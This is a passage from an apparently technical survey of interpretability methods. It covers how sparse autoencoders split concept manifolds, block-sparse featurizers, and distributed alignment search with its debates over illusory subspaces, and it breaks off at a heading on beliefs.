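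Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that their feature directions matched poorly, as did their activation strengths on random text. But the activation strengths matched well on inputs from a single manifold. So different SAEs can divide a manifold into different features and still capture the same shape, which may explain part of the instability between dictionaries trained on the same data.

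### Grouping features by when they fire

If no single feature measures the concept, the next step is to find the group that does. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the angles between their directions, which worked for the weekday circle. But features that compactly capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and features on distant patches of a shattered one can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they fire, with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The procedure has four steps:

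1. For every input, record each feature as sᵢ = +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. This discards the strengths.
2. Fit the probability of each pattern of active features as p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over all pairs. The field hᵢ reflects how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ reflects how features i and j depend on each other once all the other features are known.
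3. Divide the features into groups with strong couplings inside them, ignoring the sign of the couplings.
4. Check whether a few dimensions explain most of the variation in a group's strengths, as they should if the group represents a manifold.

Suppose a feature has a field of −2 and a coupling of 1 with one other feature. In this model, the log-odds that it fires are 2(−2 + 1) = −2 when the other feature is active, a probability of 12%, and 2(−2 − 1) = −6 when it is not, a probability of 0.25%. With a coupling of −1, the two probabilities swap. With a coupling of 0, the probability is the same whether or not the other feature is active.

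Couplings can distinguish direct from indirect dependence. Features for "December" and "skiing" may often fire together because both are associated with snow. If "December" gives no further information about "skiing" once the snow feature is known, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated. A feature that fires on nearly everything gets a large field and weak couplings, so it doesn't cause unrelated features to be grouped together.

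The signs of the couplings indicate the regime. Under compact capture, the features fire together and most couplings are positive. Under shattering, one feature's activity rules out the others, so most couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs, because overlapping features fire together and distant ones exclude each other. Because step 3 ignores the sign, seven mutually exclusive weekday features can form one group.

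Bhalla and colleagues used labels to choose the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature), then compared five measures of similarity between those features. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, while the angle between feature directions and the ordinary correlation between firing strengths did not. But a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, worked about as well as the Ising couplings. The comparison used only nine features. It is good evidence against relying on angles, but weak evidence that the Ising model is worth the extra effort. The Ising model should help most under shattering, where features for the same concept never fire together and the simpler measure would treat them as unrelated.

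Even there, the advantage may be hard to obtain. If two features each fire on one token in a thousand, they would fire together by chance on about one token in a million. Not seeing them together in a million tokens is little evidence that they exclude each other, so rare concepts need very large samples. Two separate concepts that depend directly on each other can also produce a strong coupling, so a strong coupling doesn't prove that two features belong to the same concept.

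On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the full procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold that the researchers had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific text, from precise results to large measurement errors. They present this manifold as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. The uncertainty a text describes is different from the model's own uncertainty about an answer, and measuring either would require labelled examples and a steering test. Bhalla and colleagues had labelled examples and a steering test for temperature and colours. Moving activations along the curve changed the words the model predicted for a temperature or colour.

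### What a larger dictionary adds

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary may not capture missing concepts, because the SAE may use the additional features on manifolds it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat this as an allocation problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n features reduce the loss on a concept to n^−β. A large α means that frequency falls quickly with rank, and a small β means that the loss on a manifold falls slowly but keeps falling as many more features are added to it.

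If β is larger than α, the number of concepts an SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of features N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because refining a common manifold reduces the loss more than learning a rare concept does. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary a hundred times larger finds about 25 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

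Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features, and in six to eight dimensions β was about 0.05. But when they let the distance from the centre vary, as it would for a concept that varies in intensity, the loss levelled off after about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider varying intensity more realistic and call this probably the strongest argument against the bad case.

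The value of α in real models is even less certain. One of their estimates uses the firing frequencies of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They derive an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, but in their formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. Covering a manifold with many features also distorts the frequencies, so the estimate is weak evidence either way. In the one Gemma layer they examined, few features had a near-duplicate, although many should if thousands of features were crowded onto one manifold. They leave the question open. Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that real SAEs use more features per manifold than they need, but not that this excess grows without limit as dictionaries get larger.

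Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied reconstruction error in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error falls more slowly with dictionary size in some layers than in others, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted these differences better than its depth did. Dimension and curvature are correlated in real layers, so they trained further SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds to separate the two effects.

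| Share of variation explained | By dimension alone | By curvature alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast the error falls with dictionary size | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Error left with the largest dictionary | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first row covers only manifolds with seven or more dimensions. SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. A sum of a few directions lies in a flat subspace, so it can closely match a curved manifold near one point but fits worse farther away, and more so when the curvature is greater. In the six Gemma layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate a final error, that error was higher where the manifold was more curved and had more dimensions.

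Zaher and colleagues don't show that this limit would persist with an unlimited dictionary. In principle it shouldn't, at least for a single manifold, because a dictionary with a direction for every point would reconstruct the manifold perfectly. But each feature would then stand for a single value, which is the extreme case of shattering. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE represents a concept in a useful form.

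### Is grouping enough?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, so the remaining problem is how its features are organised. Two findings support this. Different SAEs agree on the shape of a manifold, and the Ising groups recover known manifolds. Simpler grouping can also work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) grouped a driving model's features by the correlation between their firing patterns and obtained four groups of 27 to 64 features. The groups matched the car's intended route and speed, although the grouping used neither. They could still reflect types of scene, such as junctions, that correlate with both. Researchers already use such groups as units of analysis. For example, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sorts SAE features into 814 groups by how much information one feature's firing gives about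 another's.

The strongest evidence against relying on grouping comes from checking the groups against known answers. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) did this using artificial data with 64 straight and 64 curved concepts, four of them present in each sample. They measured how well the features or groups recovered each concept's contribution, first when concepts occurred independently and then when they tended to occur together.

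| Method | R², independent concepts | R², correlated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features without grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouping by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouping by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping clearly helps, but correlated concepts can end up merged in one group. Partial correlation, which accounts for other features as the Ising coupling does, lost much less accuracy than ValuePCA, another method based on firing statistics. This supports the reasoning behind the Ising model, although the best result still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained on clean data. The block-sparse featurizer from *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which learns groups of directions during training, reached 0.77 in both cases. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to recover manifolds from SAEs trained on real vision models, using methods that included an Ising-style analysis,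 but report little success.

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training possible but unreliable, because features that respond to several things blur the firing patterns. Dilution, the regime they found in Llama, makes this worse. Groups are distinct under compact capture or shattering, where the couplings within a group mostly have the same sign, but they are less distinct under dilution and need the additional check in step 4.

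The evidence therefore supports the claim that SAEs keep most of the information about a manifold, but not that grouping features reliably recovers it. This is a minor problem for years and temperatures because labels are easy to produce. A researcher can fit the curve directly to the activations, then use it to check whether a group of features is complete. For a manifold found only through grouping, such as uncertainty in scientific text, researchers can't run this check until someone collects labels.

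## Arches and curve angles: learning a subspace for each concept

The block-sparse featurizer from *Structuring Sparsity* learns a block of directions for each concept, rather than grouping an SAE's features after training. Each block spans a small subspace. In DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, one block responds to arches. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun show that the position within this block changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to its top, in both viaducts and churches. The strength of a single feature could indicate that an arch is present, but not which part of the arch the feature is responding to.

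### How a block-sparse featurizer works

The basic version, which the study calls vanilla, has four steps:

1. A linear encoder computes a code z = Wh + b from the activation h. There is no ReLU, so entries can be negative.
2. The featurizer divides the code into G blocks of equal size, z₁ to z_G.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖ (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and sets the others to zero.
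4. It rebuilds the activation as the sum of D_g z_g over the remaining blocks, where the columns of D_g are the directions of block g.

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. With blocks of size one, the result is a Top-K SAE whose strengths can be negative.

Suppose three blocks of size two have codes (3, 4), (4, 0) and (−1, 2). Their norms are 5, 4 and about 2.2, so with k = 2 the featurizer keeps the first two blocks. Keeping the two largest single entries instead would drop the 3 and lose the position within the first block. If that block held the weekday circle, its norm of 5 would measure how strongly a weekday is present, and its angle of 53° would give which one. The angle's zero point is arbitrary, because rotating a block's directions within their plane changes the code but not the reconstruction. The researchers therefore describe positions along the block's principal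 components, the perpendicular directions in which its contributions vary most.

The Grassmannian variant requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and of length 1. It uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor for all blocks. The group-lasso variant replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on the sum of the blocks' norms, and multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), where θ is a learned threshold. With θ = 1, the code (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2). Its norm falls from 5 to 4, which understates the concept's strength, as in an SAE with a sparsity penalty, but the angle stays the same.

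### Recovering known shapes

The researchers compared these designs with an SAE on artificial activations, each the sum of points from four of 128 known shapes. They measured how well the best-matching block recovered each shape's contribution. The three variants reached an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with the true subspaces. A Top-K SAE reached 0.53, even though the researchers used as many of its best-fitting features for each shape as the shape had dimensions.

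These data satisfy the featurizer's assumptions exactly, and the researchers chose the best settings for each method. Even so, Jerpelea and Ananthram found on similar data that blocks can split a concept much as SAE features do. In each of ten training runs, every shape either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to reach it with eight. Each shape fitted into a single block in at least one run. When two blocks shared a shape, they usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace.

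Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even when there was exactly one block per shape. A different selection rule, which stops strongly overlapping blocks from being active together, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

### Curve angles in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, provides a test on a real network where researchers already knew what to look for. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves within a narrow range of angles. These ranges had gaps between them, and in 2024 Liv Gorton found dictionary features that fill most of those gaps. Each neuron or feature covers only some of the angles, but a single block of size 16 is active at all of them and reconstructs the whole range as one connected shape.

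To see how the block represents the angle θ, the researchers rotated artificial curves through 360° and divided the block's changing contribution m(θ) into harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. The first harmonic completes one cycle as the curve rotates through 360°, so it distinguishes all angles. The second completes two cycles, so it is the same for curves at 30° and 210°. Some of the known neurons also respond the same way every 180°, and the researchers conclude that these neurons read the second harmonic.

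Any response that repeats every 360° can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding higher harmonics could mean very little. As a control, the researchers kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block.

| Harmonic | Repeats every | Share of variation in the block | Share in the network's own response | Share in the noise control |
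| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| Second | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% | 0.04% |
| Third | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% | 0.04% |
| Fourth | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% | 0.04% |

The higher harmonics are therefore real structure in the network's response. Each harmonic takes two dimensions, so a single angle takes at least six here. A measure based only on the first harmonic would miss about 40% of the variation. The researchers did not intervene on the block, so they haven't shown that later layers of InceptionV1 use all of it.

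### Lighting and pretzels

For DINOv3, the researchers created ground truth by rendering twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun. They searched for blocks whose contribution changed with the lighting in the same way for all twelve, and found one for brightness and one for cast shadows. The norm of the brightness block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. But they found both blocks using these same 3D models, so testing on new objects would be stronger evidence.

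Blocks were also better than single SAE features at detecting ImageNet classes. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which fitted a separate direction within the block for each class, while an SAE feature has only one direction. Maps of where a concept was active in an image were about five times smoother with blocks of size four than with single features.

The researchers tested steering in Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. They prompted the model for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen position for four of these steps. Different positions gave pretzels with different twists and braids. Similar experiments changed the brim of a hat or the milk pattern in coffee. The images suggest that position within a block controls variation within the concept, but the study gives no numerical comparison with steering by SAE features.

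### How many dimensions does a concept need?

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so the researchers couldn't use reconstruction error to choose the block size. They instead estimated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. This description length has four parts: which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in specifying what is active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes log₂(8,192 choose 16), or about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, those 16 blocks cover 48 directions out of 24,576. Identifying 48 separate SAE features out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits.

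They trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, with block sizes from 1 to 32. In the main comparison, they allowed an error of 20% of the variance, which hardly affected image classification or segmentation. At that error, the Grassmannian variant gave the shortest descriptions at block sizes of two to four, and beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity. The vanilla variant did best at block sizes of one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. They held the number of active units fixed in these comparisons, so the SAE had fewer directions in total than the block featurizer. The researchers note that the differences near the best size are small, and trust the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size.

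A block may not use all of its dimensions. To measure how many it uses, the researchers computed the stable rank of its codes. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure its size along perpendicular directions, this is

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Singular values of 3, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of (9 + 4 + 1)/9, or about 1.6, while three equal values give 3. Across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, Fel and colleagues report an average stable rank between two and four. The average stayed near three even when each block had 16 dimensions available.

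This result depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. The study also computed the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. In the example, the shares are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, so the effective rank is 2.3. For vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of size 16, the effective rank was about ten. The typical block in DINOv3 therefore has a few strong dimensions and several weaker ones.

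Neither measure shows whether these dimensions belong to one concept. On artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks containing up to three unrelated straight-line concepts. A block with three of them would look three-dimensional even though each concept has only one dimension.

### Subspaces in language models

The results so far come from vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that block-sparse featurizers may suit language and video poorly, because concepts that are hierarchical or develop over time probably need other designs. The best evidence that blocks can help with language comes from the subspace-aware SAEs of Dalili and Mahdavi. These work much like vanilla block-sparse featurizers, but add a penalty on the singular values of each block's reconstruction map D_gW_g. The penalty shrinks dimensions that contribute little, so blocks of the same nominal size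 can use different numbers of dimensions.

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 blocks of size six with three kinds of SAE with the same total number of directions. The table shows the best of the three SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
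| Mean absorption across ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The fourth row matters most for measuring a concept. It compares classifiers that used either one block or up to six SAE features to predict, for example, which weekday a text mentioned. The block did better, which suggests that it keeps information that an ordinary SAE spreads over many features through dilution. The block's explanations score lower, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

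Dalili and Mahdavi also steered Mistral 7B. Removing the month block's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing other blocks or random directions left it at about 85%. This shows that the block affects whether the model names a month, but it doesn't show that a position within the block determines which month the model names.

Bilinear autoencoders reconstruct the products of all pairs of entries in an activation instead of the activation itself. Each unit computes

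z = λ₁(v₁·h)² + λ₂(v₂·h)² + …

If v₁ and v₂ span the weekday circle and both weights are 1, then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every day. The unit detects weekdays in general, and the projections v₁·h and v₂·h give the particular day. The unit's value is the same for h and −h, so only the projections can distinguish opposite points. Because v and λ are part of the trained weights, researchers can find a unit's subspace without running any text through the model. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used this approach in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year.

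*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen 3.5. When the number of directions that could be combined was limited, five dimensions captured most units well. Without that limit, units consistently used many more dimensions, so the low number is partly due to the limit. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15–50% of individual units, but their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The paper leaves interventions to future work.

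Two public releases apply vanilla block-sparse featurizers to Qwen3-8B. In *bsf_070926*, asher577 (2026) trained 4,096 blocks of size 64, but only 362 remained in use, and about eight always-active blocks accounted for half the energy. *bsf_071226* (2026) adds a selection bias in favour of rarely used blocks, which kept 1,927 of 2,048 in use. Its FVE was 0.848, compared with 0.803 for an SAE, but this is weak evidence that blocks suit language better, because the featurizer uses 1,024 numbers per token (16 blocks of 64) and the SAE uses 80.

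Robot models, which combine images with written instructions, also give mixed results. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers made a robot model reach for a different object by changing a few blocks or SAE features. At the noun in the instruction, an average of 2.2 blocks reproduced 84% of the effect of swapping the activation, and 3.5 SAE features reproduced 82%. In the image tokens, 20 blocks reproduced 85%, and 36 SAE features reproduced 97%. Each block had three dimensions, so both cases used fewer blocks than SAE features, but more individual values. Blocks of size 16 had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

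### Block size and number are assumptions too

A block-sparse featurizer relaxes the SAE's assumption that every concept has one dimension, but researchers still have to choose the size and number of blocks before they know the network's concepts. A concept has to be split across several blocks if they are too small, and unrelated concepts can share a block that is too large. The penalty in subspace-aware SAEs only partly solves this. On artificial data, it lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above one.

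Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four of their selection methods failed. Concepts settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a better assignment would have had a lower loss. In DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, most concepts were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect. A block may therefore contain only part of a concept, or more than one. For a concept with known values, researchers can check this by comparing the block with a subspace fitted directly to those values.

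## A price between two bounds: finding a variable by swapping activations

Suppose a language model has to answer "Yes" if a price is between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and "No" otherwise. It could compare the price with each bound, or it could calculate the midpoint, 5.00, and check whether the price is within 2.50 of it. Both algorithms give the same answers, so the model's outputs can't show which one it uses. A probe can't settle the question either, because the model's activations might encode the midpoint without the model using it.

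*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to test such hypotheses. DAS starts from a hypothetical algorithm and searches for a subspace that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables, whereas a block-sparse featurizer learns its subspaces without labels.

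### Swapping part of an activation

The method has five steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, a small program whose intermediate variables have known values for every input.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the causal model on the base, but set one variable to the value it has for the source. The result is the predicted answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the activations at one layer and position: z = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
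4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's z with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the predicted answer becomes more likely, and repeat over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Step 4 is an interchange intervention. It replaces the base activation h_b with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source activation and the columns of P are the k directions that R maps to the swapped coordinates.

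Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20° into two neurons, and it outputs "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input gives the causal model two 1s, so it predicts "true". The neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping in the source's first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Undoing the rotation before the swap recovers the coordinates (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back then gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

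Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the causal model's prediction. Even an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds the variable in the form the researcher had in mind. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second. A further rotation split this subspace into separate parts for the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so it apparently encoded the words rather than the relation between them. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, the same test stayed at chance, so the subspace found in that network did encode the relation.

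### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca is small and old by current standards, but this was the first use of DAS on a general-purpose language model. Each prompt gave a price range and then an amount, and asked whether the amount fell within the range. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly.

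In one of their pairs, the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, while the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "No", because 1.50 is too low and 9.50 is too high. The variable "the amount is above the lower bound" is false for the base and true for the source, so swapping in the source's value makes the base count as above its lower bound. The base amount was already below its upper bound, so the causal model predicts "Yes" after the swap. Neither input leads to this answer on its own, so the swap can't succeed by just copying the source's answer.

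Wu and colleagues compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows the highest IIA at any layer and position, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Causal model | What the swap changes | Best IIA | Random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
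| Mid-point | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | Both bounds as a single variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca therefore seems to check the bounds separately. The rotation also worked on new inputs. When the researchers trained it on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, the best IIA was 0.95. It was 0.83 when they either changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False" or put unrelated sentences before the instruction.

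As a control, they ran the method on a LLaMA model with random weights. The best IIA was 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and IIA fell to zero on the tests with new inputs. So DAS can exploit accidental structure in a large network, but here that structure didn't generalise.

Their version of the method also learns how many coordinates to swap. Successful alignments used 5–10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. A yes-or-no variable needs only one dimension, so these subspaces may well contain other information. The comparison covers only the four algorithms the researchers thought of, and another could fit better. A low score might also mean that DAS missed a variable the model uses.

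### Comparison with SAE features and neurons

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS with other methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained masks to select which neurons or which SAE features to swap, again with the goal of matching the causal model's predictions. They also tried swapping the whole activation.

The test pairs have to separate variables that usually go together. In multiple-choice questions, the right answer's position and its letter are separate variables. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, and the source labels them P to S, with the second option, Q, correct. Swapping the position should make the model answer B, while swapping the letter should make it answer Q. For facts about cities, half the tests ask about a different attribute from the swapped one. For example, swapping a city's continent should leave the answer about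 its language unchanged. This directly tests whether the subspace responds to a correlated concept.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from an open competition on the benchmark. One team entered this part of the competition, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions. The table shows the IIA in percent at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column gives the better of the team's two entries.

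| Variable | Whole activation | SAE features | Neurons | DAS | Non-linear DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the right answer | 68 | 65 | 73 | 91 | 94 |
| Letter of the right answer | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carried one in addition | 45 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 72 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 57 | 59 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 57 | 64 | 70 | 79 |

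DAS unsurprisingly beats SAE features, because it learns its directions for the variable in question. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask, and SAE features did no better than neurons. Dilution alone doesn't explain this result well, because the mask could select any number of features.

No method convincingly located a variable for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it non-linearly, as in an onion representation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds by computing remainders on several circles. This fits the first explanation, because such an algorithm may not need to carry anything.

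### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that a swap can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

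With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its part along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The base activation (1, 0, 1) therefore becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced x. The swap used the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant unit, which changed the output.

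Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find a single direction for whether that name comes first or second. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

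| Location of the swap | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward neurons, layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 124% | 141% | 128% |

In the feed-forward neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, removing the part that the relevant attention heads can't read made little difference. They therefore consider DAS usable there, provided researchers check what the direction depends on.

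Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that this check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is obviously right, but it too has a disconnected part, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part takes away 80% of the effect, so the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They see such effects as ordinary facts about a network's geometry and would regard a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure.

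They also point out that the swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward neurons changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components usually contribute to the same signal. Their second experiment avoids this dispute, because DAS directions in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers changed the answers to factual questions, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Removing the directions' disconnected part eliminated the effect.

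Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the dispute into something researchers can measure. They compare each learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, swapping the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). These changes add up to w·Δ over any full set of perpendicular directions, so one direction can exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest change that one direction can produce is

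½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖).

In the three-unit network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). Swapping all three activations changes the output by 4. Swapping only along the single direction with the largest effect changes it by 8.3, and the remaining directions together contribute −4.3. DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows, so training favours such directions.

Across six small language models, swapping the learned direction moved the answer significantly further than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of this excess but only 10% of the whole activation's effect, so much of the excess comes from drawing attention to tokens that the model would otherwise largely ignore. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared.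 They recommend reporting both effects side by side.

By this measure, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has some excess, at 141% against 124%. The comparison suits tasks where the predicted answer is the source's own answer. It is less informative for the price-tagging pair, where swapping the whole activation for the amount should give "No" because 9.50 is above both ranges.

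### Maps that could fit any algorithm

The definition of a causal abstraction doesn't require the map between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, so even a perfect IIA would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

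The price-tagging task shows roughly why. The mid-point can be calculated from any activation that holds both bounds. A sufficiently flexible map could do this calculation itself, store the result in a separate coordinate, and convert the swapped coordinates back into an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The mid-point hypothesis would then score perfectly even if Alpaca never computed a mid-point.

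One reply is to allow only rotations, as most researchers do. This may exclude few real cases, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing such a variable non-linearly. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, so they could easily have missed one. The onion representations in small recurrent networks also show that non-linear codes are possible. Sutter and colleagues don't dispute that restrictions help, but they argue that the restriction is itself an assumption about how models encode information, and that once researchers relax it, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a higher score.

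Controls can also limit the problem. A map that computes the variable itself, instead of finding it in the network, should succeed on a network with random weights or fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues ran both tests on the price-tagging task. Rotations need these controls too, because Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the IIA of an untrained network when its hidden layer was far larger than its input, though not when the layer was small.

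The non-linear entries in the benchmark competition raised the IIA for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but this gain is hard to interpret. They could be isolating the variable better or partly computing it themselves. The more complex entry uses its additional network only during training, which may limit how much it computes the variable, and it did about as well as the simpler one. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls before concluding that the variables they found are in the model.

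## Beliefs: reading probabilities and propositions

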